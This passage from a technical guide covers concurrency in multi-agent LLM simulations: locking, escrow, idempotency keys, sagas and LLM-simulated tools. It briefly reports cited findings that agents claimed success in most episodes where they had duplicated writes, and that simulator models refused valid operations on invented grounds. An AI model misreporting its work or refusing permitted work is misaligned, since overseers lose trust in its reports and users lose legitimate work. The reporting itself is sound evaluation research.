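| Conditional update | Lost updates and broken limits in one row | Rules that cover several rows need extra work |
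| Version check with retry | Conflicts over any row whose version it checks | Repeated work when many agents compete |
| Database constraint | Broken limits in one row | Does not detect lost updates or wrong views |

A single writer is a program that takes tool calls from a queue and completes each one before starting the next. Calls never overlap, so no race can occur within a call. The single writer also provides strict serializability, as long as it sends each response after committing. For example, if agent A receives its receipt before agent B sends a query, the writer has already committed A's payment.

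With row locking, a transaction locks each row before using it, and other transactions that need the row must wait. Berenson and colleagues cite the central theorem that transactions are serializable if they lock everything they read or write and take no new locks after releasing one. The locks must also cover rows that do not exist yet. If the balance is the sum of the transfers, locking the existing transfers does not stop another agent from adding one, so both payments should lock the account's own row first.

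Locks can also cause deadlock. If A locks the first account and waits for the second while B locks the second and waits for the first, neither can continue. The usual solution is for every transaction to lock accounts in the same order, such as alphabetical order. A transaction should never hold a lock while a language model generates an agent's next action, since that can take minutes.

A conditional update combines the check and the change in one statement. With a `balance` column added to the accounts table, and amounts in cents, a $70 payment would look like this:

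```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE accounts SET balance = balance - 7000
WHERE ledger = 'USD' AND id = 'shared' AND balance >= 7000;
-- If no row changed, roll back and report insufficient funds.

UPDATE accounts SET balance = balance + 7000
WHERE ledger = 'USD' AND id = 'supplier';

INSERT INTO transfers (id, ledger, from_account, to_account, amount)
VALUES ('t-102', 'USD', 'shared', 'supplier', 7000);

COMMIT;
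```

If A has already paid $60, leaving a balance of 4,000 cents, the first statement changes nothing and the environment rejects B's payment. This works even at read committed, because the database checks the condition against the current balance while it has the row locked. In *The Escrow Transactional Method*, O'Neil (1986) describes a system designed in the mid-1970s that used the same idea. It let programmers verify that enough stock remained before subtracting from it, and it repeated the check just before committing.

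A conditional update on one account can't enforce a joint limit on two. The simplest solution is to store the joint balance in its own row and require every withdrawal to update that row, which it can do only if the balance stays at or above zero. Both $100 withdrawals then have to update the same row, and the second fails because only $20 remains.

A version check suits changes that are too complicated for one statement. Each row has a version number that increases with every change. A transaction records the version when it reads the row and writes its result only if the version is still the same. Otherwise it starts again with fresh data. Kubernetes updates its quota totals this way, and *S-Bus* (2026) applies the method to text that language-model agents share. To prevent write skew, the transaction has to check the versions of all the rows it read, including those it did not change.

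If a write is set to fail when another agent has changed the row first, failures become more common as more agents update that row. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, tested such writes with clients in three data centres updating one counter. With 100 clients, 50% of the operations failed, and with 200, 90% did. Each client waited only a tenth of a second between operations, whereas agents usually take seconds to choose their next call, so the same number of agents would cause far fewer failures. When Balegas and colleagues instead sent all updates for a counter to one server, which applied them in turn, throughput no longer fell as they added clients.

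Finally, a constraint such as `CHECK (balance >= 0)` makes the database reject any change that would overdraw an account, even if a programmer forgot to check. This safeguard would not catch the lost update, because the $70 it left is not a negative balance. The environment also has to turn the database's error into a message that a bank might send.

### Escrow and bounded counters

These methods make agents take turns with a popular account. O'Neil wanted many transactions to use one total at the same time, even if each took a long time to finish. His escrow method uses the fact that additions and subtractions give the same result in any order. Instead of locking the total, the database keeps track of the lowest and highest values it could reach, depending on which unfinished transactions succeed. His example starts with 100 units of stock:

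| Event | Lowest possible | If everything succeeds | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First buyer sets aside 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Second buyer sets aside 20 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Someone starts to return 30 | 30 | 60 | 130 |
| First buyer completes | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Second buyer cancels | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| The return completes | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The database accepts a purchase only if the lowest possible value does not fall below the lower limit, so no combination of completed and cancelled purchases can break that limit. For an upper limit, such as the space in a warehouse, the database checks the highest possible value in the same way. The lowest possible value equals the available amount in the earlier ledger.

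This cautious method sometimes refuses purchases that would have been possible. After the second buyer's request, a third buyer who wants 40 units is refused, because only 30 are certain to remain. If the first buyer then cancelled, there would have been enough for the third. Real shops behave similarly when goods are in other customers' baskets, so agents should not find the refusal strange if the tool returns a message that the missing units are on hold.

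O'Neil also let each buyer set a condition. In his example, the second buyer required at least 30 units to remain, which prevented the first from taking another 20. He doubted that such conditions were worth the trouble and suggested that an administrator set one limit for everyone. A simulation should also use one shared limit, since an agent could hardly work out why another buyer's private condition had blocked its order.

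Bounded counters extend escrow to several servers by splitting the limit into local allowances. In an example from Balegas and colleagues, a counter starts at 40 and may not fall below 10, so the servers can subtract 30 in total. The first server holds all 30 units of this allowance and gives 10 to each of the other two. After some activity, the allowances look like this:

| Server | Initial or added | Received | Given away | Spent | Left |
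|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Third | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 31 | 20 | 20 | 11 | 20 |

The counter stands at 10 + 20 = 30. Each server can approve a purchase within its own allowance without contacting the others, because the three allowances together can never exceed what remains. Balegas and colleagues tested this by having clients use up a counter that started at 6,000. Their bounded counters never broke the limit, while ordinary replicated counters exceeded it by more as the number of clients grew.

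The disadvantage is that an agent may see enough money but be unable to spend it. In the table, 20 units remain, but no server can approve a purchase of 12 without first obtaining more allowance from another. Balegas and colleagues reduce these delays by having servers with small allowances request more in the background. A server may also show an outdated total, so an author who uses bounded counters gives up the guarantee that B will see A's payment.

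In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), Zhu and Wang propose the same approach for agents' real budgets. Each credit belongs to only one agent at a time, and that agent can pass it to its helpers. They argue that agents who lose contact can keep spending safely only if each already has its own share of the budget. Otherwise, if the budget covers only one more $10 payment and two groups can't communicate, neither can tell whether the other has already made it.

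### Which rules need coordination

Splitting a limit is only worthwhile if agents would otherwise have to wait for one another, and some rules never require waiting. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) devised a test for identifying these rules in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*. Two servers start from the same valid state and make valid changes without communicating, and their results are then combined. If the combined state is always valid, the rule needs no coordination.

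Deposits pass this test for the rule "balance ≥ 0", because adding money twice can't take an account below zero. Payments fail it. If an account holds $100 and each server approves a $60 payment, each server's own result is a valid $40, but the combined balance is −$20. In terms of a simulated business, their results look like this:

| Rule | Action | Needs coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Balance is never below zero | Deposit | No |
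| Balance is never below zero | Payment | Yes |
| Use is never above the quota | Delete a file | No |
| Use is never above the quota | Write a file | Yes |
| Balance matches the recorded transfers | Add a transfer | No |
| Order numbers are unique | Take any number from the server's own range | No |
| Order numbers have no gaps | Take the next number | Yes |
| Every reading is up to date | Read or write | Yes |

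Conservation rules are easier to maintain than limit rules. In a double-entry ledger, combining two servers' entries can't create or destroy money. The environment must make both sides of a transfer visible together, but it can do this without making one agent wait for another. Bailis and colleagues applied their test to TPC-C, a standard benchmark that imitates a wholesale supplier, and found that 10 of its 12 rules needed no coordination. The other two require consecutive order numbers.

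A rule can matter to agents even if it doesn't involve money. For example, if agent A receives order number 1041 and agent B receives 1043, they may wonder who placed order 1042. Many real shops skip numbers, so a simulation's author can too, as long as the documentation doesn't promise a continuous sequence.

The last row limits how much these results can help a simulation, because agents that exchange messages need current readings, and current readings always require coordination. Coordination is slow over long distances. Bailis and colleagues calculated that two servers in Virginia and Oregon that must agree on every change could complete only about 12 conflicting operations per second, while a single machine could complete tens or even hundreds of thousands.

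### When a single writer is enough

For most simulations, a single writer is the best choice. It prevents all four races, it makes readings current, and it leaves the author with no locks to order or retries to write. To see whether one writer can keep up, multiply the number of calls per second by the time each takes:

share of time the writer is busy = calls per second × seconds per call

Suppose 100 agents each make one call every five seconds, and the writer needs 5 milliseconds to check and record each call. The writer receives 20 calls per second and is busy 20 × 0.005 = 10% of the time. It would need 140 seconds to process the roughly 28,000 tool calls in a run of the simulated town in Pokhara. Waiting times grow quickly as the writer gets close to being busy 100% of the time, so an author should leave plenty of spare capacity for bursts of calls, such as when a quota resets.

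The writer will fall behind if it has to wait for something slow. If a language model takes three seconds to write the response to each call, 20 calls per second would create 60 seconds of work every second. The writer should do only the arithmetic and the recording, and another program should write any text before or after the writer's turn.

Each turn must still include every step of an operation. If the writer checks the balance in one turn and subtracts the payment in another, it can overdraw the account, just as two overlapping transactions can. A purchase's other records, including its confirmation email, belong in the same turn.

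The order of the queue also determines which agent gets the last item in stock. If the queue handles calls in the order they arrive, models that respond faster will get it more often, which could affect a comparison between models. A fixed order, as in BazaarBench, gives an advantage to whichever agent comes first when two want the same thing. To avoid both effects, an author can collect the calls that arrive in the same simulated minute and process them in random order. The environment should save the order it used so that researchers can replay the run and get the same balances.

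Separate runs don't share money or stock, so each can have its own writer and database. An evaluator can therefore run a thousand copies of a simulation without coordinating them. One writer is no longer enough when a single simulated economy has to run on several machines, or when calls arrive faster than one program can record them. Even then, an author can first divide unrelated accounts among several writers, and use escrow or bounded counters only for the few accounts that every agent needs.

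## Handling slow decisions, retries and competing claims

A single writer makes each tool call correct, but other agents can still change the accounts between one call and the next. An ordinary program takes milliseconds between reading a value and acting on it, but Yang and colleagues point out that an agent may think for seconds or even minutes.

### Decisions based on old values

Suppose that other agents change a stock count at random moments, once every 30 seconds on average. The chance that the count changes while an agent is thinking is:

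chance of a change = 1 − e^(−thinking time ÷ average time between changes)

A program that takes 5 milliseconds to decide would act on an outdated count about once in 6,000 attempts, while an agent that thinks for 60 seconds would do so 86% of the time.

Old values also last longer in an agent. Lyu and colleagues explain that once a tool returns a value, it stays in the agent's context, the text the model reads before each step. The agent treats the value as current until it reads it again or is told of the change, so it may still be planning around a count of five cans many calls after someone sold them.

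A correct ledger does not prevent agents from duplicating each other's orders. Suppose agents A and B run a shop together, and each sees five cans on the shelf and orders 60 more. The shop can afford both orders, so both arrive and it now has 125 cans. Either agent would have stopped at 65 if it had known about the other's order. Every conservation and limit rule still holds. The order tool can check that there is enough money, but it has no record of why B wants the cans.

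An environment could let agents attach conditions to their orders, such as "only if no other order for cola is open". *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) proposes that real services accept such conditions. But if the service being imitated has no such feature, adding one would hide a mistake that real teams of agents could make. The environment only needs to list open orders where agents can find them, and leave it to the agents to look.

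Agents also can't repeat their work exactly. Suppose the program running B crashes just after B has ordered 60 cans. A restarted B might order 48 bottles instead, and the shop would receive both orders. Mraz and colleagues suggest logging every model output and tool response, so that a restarted agent reads the logged results up to the crash instead of generating new ones. They have not tested this design.

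### The life of a reservation

Because an agent may need several minutes between choosing an item and paying for it, many purchases should start with a reservation. Suppose a shop has five lamps at $40 each. A has $200, wants two lamps, and gets a reservation that lasts 15 minutes:

| Time | Step | On shelf | Of these, held | In transit | With A | A's posted balance | A's held money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
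| 10:00 | A checks the stock | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $200 | $0 |
| 10:02 | A reserves two lamps | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $200 | $80 |
| 10:06 | A confirms | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | $120 | $0 |
| Next day | The lamps arrive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | $120 | $0 |

The lamps on the shelf, in transit and with A add up to five in every row. Only the last two steps add transfers to the ledger. Mraz and colleagues recommend the same pattern, called try-confirm-cancel, for real services that agents use.

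The purchase can also end in other ways:

- **Expiry.** If A has not confirmed by 10:17, the environment releases the lamps and the $80.
- **Cancellation.** If A cancels before confirming, the environment releases both holds immediately. After confirmation, the money and lamps have already moved, so the environment needs new transfers to send them back.
- **Crash.** If the environment crashes during the reservation, the transaction leaves either both holds or neither. If A's own program crashes after reserving, the holds remain until they expire. If the connection fails after the confirmation has committed, A has paid but does not know it.

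A reservation can end only once, so the confirmation tool has to check that the reservation is still open and move the money in a single transaction. Otherwise, a confirmation at 10:17 could overlap with the expiry, and the shop might sell B the lamps that A has just paid for.

The environment should also stop counting a hold at its expiry time, even if a cleanup program deletes it later. Suppose the cleanup program runs at 10:20. If the stock tool still counts A's hold at 10:18, B sees three lamps available while A has been told that its hold has expired. Together, they can work out that two lamps are missing.

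A fifteen-minute reservation may be too short for an agent that consults others before paying, since five three-minute steps would use all of it. Mraz and colleagues leave open how real services should expire reservations without cancelling legitimate slow work. A simulation's author can avoid the problem by measuring the reservation in simulated time and not counting the time a model spends thinking. If each of A's calls takes five simulated seconds, A can make 180 of them before the reservation expires.

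### Retrying after a timeout

Suppose A sends its confirmation and receives only a timeout. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, distinguish three things that may have happened. The request may have failed, it may still be running, or it may have finished without yet appearing when A checks. They tested models on software tasks, such as creating a release, but the same reasoning applies to A's $80 payment:

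| A's next step | Request failed | Request still running | Request finished but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same idempotency key | $80 charged | $80 charged | $80 charged |
| Retry with a new key | $80 charged | $160 charged | $160 charged |
| Leave it unresolved | $0 charged | $80 charged | $80 charged |

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that a repeated request takes effect only once. To support keys, the environment saves each one together with the details of the request and the response. It then handles a request in one of three ways:

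1. If the key is new, it carries out the request.
2. If it knows the key and the details match, it returns the saved response and changes nothing.
3. If it knows the key but the details differ, it rejects the request.

The environment has to save the key in the same transaction as the payment. If it saved the payment first and then crashed, a retry would charge A again. If it saved the key first, a retry might return a receipt for a payment that never happened. It also has to keep keys for as long as agents might retry. Liu and colleagues' instructions to the models specified 24 hours.

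*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a way to compute the key from the agent's identity, the action, its details and a block of time. With one-minute blocks, however, a payment at 10:05:59 and its retry at 10:06:01 get different keys, so A pays twice. If A buys a lamp at 10:06:10 and intends to buy a second at 10:06:40, both requests get the same key, and the second request only returns a copy of the first receipt. Choosing one key for each intended purchase avoids both errors. For a reserved item, the reservation number can serve as the key because each reservation can be completed only once.

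Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well models recover from such failures. Nine models used six simulated services, including one for billing, and Li compared their actions with a ledger of what had happened. When a write had gone through but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the write in 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked before retrying. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of episodes, because they checked, found nothing and sent it again, and then both requests took effect.

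Waiting before retrying does not fully prevent duplicates. Li proves that checking alone can't guarantee that a request takes effect only once unless the agent knows the longest time a request can be in transit. The agent must eventually retry if the original request was lost, but it can't tell a lost request from a delayed one that will arrive after the retry. In a test with delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before retrying still left duplicates in 16% of episodes.

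Idempotency keys worked much better. When Li let every service accept them, the duplicate rate across four models fell from 28% to 4%. Agents retried delayed requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent no key the first time or changed it for the retry.

These rates include emails, posts and support tickets as well as charges. The billing service accepted keys for charges from the start, and the strongest models duplicated only 1.5% of writes that accepted keys when a failure hid the result. The 56% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents would double-charge through a payment service that offers keys.

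Software between the agent and the environment can also cause duplicates. Many programs that send web requests retry automatically after a timeout. When Li added such retries, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. In a simulation, A's transcript could show one payment while its balance reflects two, and A would be right to suspect the accounts. An author should disable these retries or make them reuse the original key.

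An agent's own report is a poor way to find double charges. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

Small differences in wording can affect whether agents reuse a key. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna an extra key that was not valid for the request. Luna retried with the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions when they labelled the extra key "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when they labelled it "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always used the correct key. An environment's author should therefore copy the real service's wording, or the result may partly reflect an accidental label.

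### Undoing a purchase with several steps

Some purchases take many minutes and involve several sellers, so a single transaction can't cover them. A saga divides such a purchase into steps that commit separately, and pairs each with a compensating step that undoes it. If a step fails, the saga undoes the completed steps in reverse order.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, describe a saga for a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a budget of $5,000. Suppose that the flight costs $900, the Berlin hotel $600 and the train $60, but the hotel in Cologne turns out to be full:

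| Step | Change | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| Book the flight to Berlin | −$900 | $4,100 |
| Book the Berlin hotel | −$600 | $3,500 |
| Book the train | −$60 | $3,440 |
| Cologne hotel is full | $0 | $3,440 |
| Cancel the train | +$60 | $3,500 |
| Cancel the Berlin hotel | +$600 | $4,100 |
| Cancel the flight, minus a $150 fee | +$750 | $4,850 |

The saga leaves no half-booked trip, but the budget ends up $150 lower. That money is in the airline's account, and the ledger records all six transfers.

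Other agents can see a saga's intermediate steps. An agent that reads $3,440 halfway through might turn down a $4,000 purchase that would have been affordable a few minutes later. Chang and Geng state that concurrent agents in SagaLLM produce the same final result as if they had worked one at a time in some order. Lyu and colleagues object that SagaLLM has no mechanism to enforce this for several agents, and no proof of it. Reversing the saga's steps is not enough, because it can't undo a decision that another agent made in the meantime.

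If the sellers allow it, the agent would do better to reserve the flight, both hotels and the train first, and confirm them only after all the reservations have succeeded. That way, it would learn that the Cologne hotel was full before it owed the airline a fee.

A compensating step, such as a refund, can fail too. Each refund needs its own idempotency key so that a retry after a crash does not issue it twice. The seller may also have spent the money. If B sold something to A for $80 and has only $20 left, the simulation's author has to decide whether B's account may go below zero or whether B owes A the other $60.

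In SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensating steps and a separate agent validates them. A simulation with a double-entry ledger doesn't need a model to reverse payments, because ordinary code can swap the two accounts in each transfer and then apply any fee. SagaLLM's experiments used planning problems, such as getting family members home in time for Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay, and did not test refunds.

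### CoAgent, S-Bus and state footprints

Three recent methods try to stop agents from acting on stale reads. They differ mainly in what happens after a conflict.

Lyu and colleagues' CoAgent ranks the agents before work starts. The agents work at the same time, but CoAgent is designed to produce the result they would have produced by working one after another in rank order. If one changes something that a later-ranked agent has read, CoAgent notifies the later-ranked agent, which decides whether to repair its plan. If two changes arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes and reapplies them using an undo step that each tool provides. It can't undo a payment, so a payment has to wait until all earlier-ranked agents have finished.

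On Lyu and colleagues' ten workloads, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running agents one at a time, and its results were correct nearly as often, with a difference of about 5%. Locking was only 1.04 times as fast, largely because agents often deadlocked. Restarting an agent after each conflict was slower than running agents one at a time and used 1.83 times as many text tokens.

CoAgent hides later-ranked agents' changes from earlier-ranked ones, so agents that compare what they see could mistake an intended difference for an accounting error. For example, if B ranks after A and reserves two of the five lamps, B sees three available while A still sees five.

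*S-Bus* checks versions on a server that logs what each agent has read. The server rejects a change if anything else the agent read has since changed. In a test where agents planned data systems, none of 638 saved changes relied on outdated reads, compared with 590 of 639 without the check. But the server could detect only 26.1% of the information that agents used at each step, because the rest was already in their conversation history.

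This check is too strict for a busy account. If A reads a balance of $1,000 and B then spends $10, the server would reject A's $75 purchase even though the remaining $990 covers it. A conditional update would accept the purchase.

Mraz and colleagues describe each task by its state footprint, which is everything it reads and writes. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes, and conflicting tasks have to run in order. They tested this on a change to Django, a software framework. The change required one central edit and updates to the code that depended on it. Running tasks in parallel in their planned order took about 40% less time than running them one by one, but the result was wrong because the plan had missed some dependencies.

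The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planning model, which found the missing dependencies. The repaired plan was correct and took about 19% less time than running the tasks one by one (a 1.23x speedup), which was about half the time saving of the failed plan. This was a single task, and the planner found the dependencies only after a failure, so the test does not show that a planner could find them in advance.

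| Method | After a conflict | Main result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAgent | The agent repairs its plan | Nearly as correct as sequential work and 1.4 times as fast | Office tasks and Kubernetes |
| S-Bus | The server rejects the change | 0 of 638 changes relied on outdated reads | Code and planning text |
| State footprints | The planner puts conflicting tasks in order | Correct and 1.23 times as fast as sequential work | Code |

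None of these tests involved money or stock. Li's study did include charges and refunds, but it examined retries by a single agent, not competition between several.

Evaluators should also consider whether a method belongs in the environment or whether the agents should coordinate themselves. Few banks, for example, tell a customer's agent which of its plans a payment has affected. In *CoAct*, the agents jointly choose each action that changes shared state before carrying it out. If the environment coordinated the agents instead, an evaluation could make a badly organised team look competent.

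### One unit left and two buyers

Suppose the shop has one lamp left, and A and B both want it. The advantage that a first-come queue gives to the faster model can be large. If response times vary randomly around averages of 4 seconds for A and 10 seconds for B, and follow an exponential distribution, A gets the lamp with probability:

10 ÷ (4 + 10) = 71%

This may be what the evaluator wants, since speed also helps in a real shop. But a busy server could change the result by slowing one of the models.

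If the environment collects orders in rounds instead, processing them in random order is only one of several possible rules:

| Rule | Who gets the lamp | Where it might be realistic |
|---|---|---|
| First arrival, without rounds | Usually the faster model | An ordinary online shop |
| Reject both | Nobody | Rarely |
| Random draw | Each buyer half the time | A ballot for concert tickets |
| Fixed priority | The same buyer every time | A shop with premium members |
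| Rotating priority | The buyers take turns | Shared equipment |
| Proportional shares | Nobody, because half a lamp is useless | A supplier rationing bulk goods |

Proportional shares only make sense for larger quantities. If ten cans remain and A wants 8 while B wants 12, A gets 4 and B gets 6. This rule rewards exaggeration, because B could get 8 cans by asking for 32. To compare models fairly without a random draw, an evaluator can run each scenario twice with fixed priorities, swapping them for the second run.

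Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, compared five such rules, although their agents competed mainly for space. In one test, six agents had to pass through a doorway, and in another, four had to visit the same central point and return home. These were the percentages of agents that reached their goals:

| Rule | Doorway | Central point |
|---|---|---|
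| Reject everyone who wants the same place | 31.25% | 0% |
| Process one agent at a time | 89.58% | 100% |
| Fixed priority | 91.67% | 100% |
| Random draw | 90.28% | 100% |
| Rotating priority | 88.89% | 100% |

Rejecting everyone treats agents equally but stops most of them from getting anything done. The other four rules performed similarly, so these results give little reason to prefer one over another. Even with random draws, about 7% of the agents at the doorway failed to move at least eight times in a row.

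A smaller test was closer to the lamp case. Four users tried to use an object with room for one to four people. An older version of the software checked each request against the state at the start of the round, and it overbooked the object in all 72 cases with more users than places. Processing the requests one at a time prevented overbooking and filled every place. Rejecting all the competing users also prevented overbooking but left the object empty.

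Simple scripts controlled the agents in these comparisons. Chen and colleagues also examined 30 earlier runs with language models, but no two agents in those runs made valid attempts to enter the same place, so the study can't show how language models react to losing, or whether a fast model gains from being processed first.

Chen and colleagues tested replay by reconstructing 12 scripted runs from their logs without calling a model, and the results matched at all 156 checkpoints. Their checks also detected all 1,332 deliberate changes to the logs, as long as the researchers had kept a separate copy of the final state. Without that copy, the checks could miss a log that ended early.

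### What to tell the losing agent

If A gets the last lamp, B's error message has to agree with what A can tell B about it:

| What happened | What B is told | What A can report |
|---|---|---|
| A reserved the lamp | None available, one on hold | A reservation and its expiry time |
| A bought the lamp | Out of stock | A receipt from before B's rejection |
| A won a random draw | Another order won the draw | A notice that it won |
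| The orders conflicted in the database, but enough stock remains | Nothing, because the environment retries B's order | An ordinary receipt |

Telling B that the lamp has been sold would be wrong in the first case. A could say that it hasn't paid yet, and the lamp might become available again a few minutes later. Rejecting both buyers would be even harder to explain, because each would learn that the other didn't get it either.

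The numbers in the error message must come from the transaction that rejected the order. If the environment rejects B's order, A then cancels, and the environment reads the stock again to write the message, B could receive "Not enough stock: 1 requested, 1 available". The message should also give the time of the check, so that B can compare it with A's receipt.

A random draw can seem unfair to agents that compare order times. If B ordered at 10:05:01 and A ordered at 10:05:03, B may wonder why A got the lamp. The shop can avoid this by announcing in advance that it will draw at random among all orders from the same minute, and by putting the time of the draw on A's receipt.

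Explaining the conflict to B can help it recover. Yang and colleagues argue that an explanation makes success more likely than a bare instruction to retry, though the agent has to process more text. Lyu and colleagues give a supporting case, in which an agent that learned which value had changed finished its repair in 6.4 seconds, while one that was only told to start again took about 29 seconds.

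A simulated shop should still give B only the information that a real shop would. It can tell B that someone else has the lamp on hold and when the hold ends, but it should not reveal that the other customer is A. If A then tells B about its reservation, A's account should match the shop's on the lamp, the quantity and the expiry time.

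## Using a language model to simulate the tools

Either ordinary code or a language model can write the shop's messages to A and B. A language model used this way, called an LLM simulator, makes up whatever a shop would plausibly reply. AISI used one for its cybersecurity exercises. The main advantage is that nobody has to program each tool. *EnvSimBench* points out that environments built by hand are expensive and cover few scenarios.

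A model can do all of this work or only part of it, which gives four designs:

- **Conversation only.** A model reads the agent's earlier calls and their results, then writes the next result.
- **State record.** The model also reads a written record of the current balances and stock, and a model updates that record after each call.
- **Code and database.** Code carries out each call on a database and puts the results into fixed templates.
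- **Hybrid.** Code computes every number, and a model writes only the text around the numbers.

| Design | Cost | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | At least one model call per tool call | Almost any tool | Invented values, and separate stock for each agent |
| State record | Often two model calls per tool call | Almost any tool | A wrong or missing update that later replies repeat |
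| Code and database | Programming at the start, then very little | Only what the author programmed | Missing features and repetitive text |
| Hybrid | Programming, plus a model call when a reply needs free text | Fixed actions, open-ended text | Text that contradicts the numbers |

Simulating the tools with a language model can take much longer than using the single writer described earlier. A run of the simulated town in Pokhara makes roughly 28,000 tool calls. If a model took three seconds to answer each one and the calls had to queue, a conversation-only simulator would need 23 hours, and one that made a second model call each time to update a state record would need 47. The single writer would need about 140 seconds.

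A model can imitate tools that nobody has time to program. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated 8,578 tools from one benchmark using only their specifications. It describes handwritten mock tools as precise but hard to extend beyond the cases their developers planned for. A developer can reduce this difficulty by having a model write a tool's code once and then testing the code. Bugs in code tend to recur under the same conditions, so they are easier to find than a model's occasional errors.

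### Two simulators with 12 units each

Suppose that agents A and B buy from the same shop, which has 12 cans. Each agent has its own conversation-only simulator, and both simulators start with the correct stock:

| Step | A's simulator | B's simulator | Correct stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| A buys 5 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| B checks the stock | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| B buys 9 | 7 | 3 | 7, because the shop should reject the order |

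The agents have bought 14 cans from a shop that had 12. Both simulators subtracted correctly, but B's conversation contains no record of A's purchase, so a better model would not prevent the overselling.

An author could put both agents' calls into one conversation with a single simulator. B's result would then depend on A's purchase only if the simulator finished answering A before it started on B. With many agents, calls would arrive faster than the model could answer them. The conversation would also contain every agent's private information, which the simulator might reveal to other agents.

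When calls overlap, updates to a shared state record can be lost. If there are 12 cans in stock and A buys 5 while B buys 4, the record can end at 7 or 8 instead of 3. This is more likely with a model than with ordinary code, because a model takes much longer between reading the record and writing to it. If the model rewrites the entire record each time, a purchase of crisps can erase a purchase of cola. If it returned a list of changes instead, calls would conflict only over values they both change.

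Separate copies are sometimes useful. Gecko lets one agent rehearse its tool calls before making them with real tools, and it starts every attempt from the same snapshot so that a failed attempt can't affect the next. But if an author reused these isolated sessions for several agents at once, each agent would have its own 12 cans instead of sharing one stock.

### How accurately models update a known state

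Sharing one record and handling one call at a time would solve the concurrency problem, but the model would still have to make each update correctly. EnvSimBench tests this under favourable conditions. For each of 400 samples from 167 environments, the model receives the complete state before a tool call, the call itself and the tool's code. It must predict the tool's reply and list every change to the state. The researchers ran the real code to get the correct answers, and an update counts as correct only if the whole resulting state matches theirs.

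Seven models from leading companies almost never changed the state when nothing should have changed. On the 300 samples where something should have, they produced the correct state only 10% to 23% of the time. Accuracy fell quickly as the number of changes rose, both in the original benchmark and in a larger set with 100 samples at each level:

| Values that should change | Correct state, original set | Correct state, larger set |
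|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |

A simple purchase changes at least four values (the buyer's and the shop's money and goods) and adds entries to the ledger. In incorrect updates with three or more changes, the models left out 68% to 79% of the new records that the tool should have created. Such omissions would be especially harmful in a ledger because it consists of these records.

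These figures also count a sample as failed if a timestamp is wrong, though a model can't predict exactly when code will run. But such values appeared in only 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes, so most of those failures had another cause. More changes don't always make a sample harder. Most models could correctly block out ten consecutive dates in a calendar because all ten changes followed one pattern. Letting the models reason before answering raised the best score on state-changing samples only from 23% to about 25%.

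The error often didn't show in the reply. For four of the models, 50% to 64% of the wrong states with three or more changes came with a reply that matched the real one exactly. An agent that bought five cans could receive a correct receipt while the stock stayed at 12, and another agent might be the first to notice the error.

Some models also contradicted the state they were given. In one sample, an agent tried to complete a task whose status was "in progress". DeepSeek-V3.2 refused because the task was "already completed", Gemini 3.1 Pro invented an unfinished dependency, and MiniMax-M2.7 claimed that the task did not exist. In another sample, DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected three wildlife sightings as duplicates recorded within a minute of one another, although they were more than 11 days apart. Three other models rejected the same sightings, wrongly claiming that latitudes such as 38.75 were invalid.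 A model simulating a bank could refuse a valid payment in the same way.

Training improved accuracy, but not enough to trust the model with a ledger. After training, a small model with 4 billion parameters reached 45.3% overall, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven other models. With five changes, it was still correct only 2% of the time.

### A rule for which facts may enter the record

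*State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a state record that PayPal researchers built to produce training conversations. One model writes each tool result using the current record, and another, the state manager, updates the record. The record may contain only facts that were there at the start or that a tool call with write permission created. If the record contains no refund, for example, a tool may not report one.

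This rule stops a model from inventing a transaction, but it does not ensure that an authorised transaction has the right amount. The state manager bases each update on the tool result that the other model has just written. If that result gives a balance of $640 instead of $565, an authorised purchase can put the error into the record, and later tools must then agree with it. A database avoids this by changing the state first and then replying from the committed result.

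Khedar and colleagues report an average score of 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding tool-call hallucinations across 49,331 conversations. This is weak evidence that the simulated numbers were right, because the score came from the system's own language-model judge, which the researchers have not calibrated against human ratings. The score also measures only whether the agent invented tool calls, parameters or results. If the simulator gave B a wrong count of 12 cans and B repeated it, that would not count as a hallucination.

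The judge read the conversation and the expected final state, but not the record after each call, so it was unlikely to notice a wrong balance midway. The researchers also don't report a run without the state manager, which would show how much the state manager contributed to the score. The scores for two other sets of conversations, about customer-relations work, were 8.62 and 7.93.

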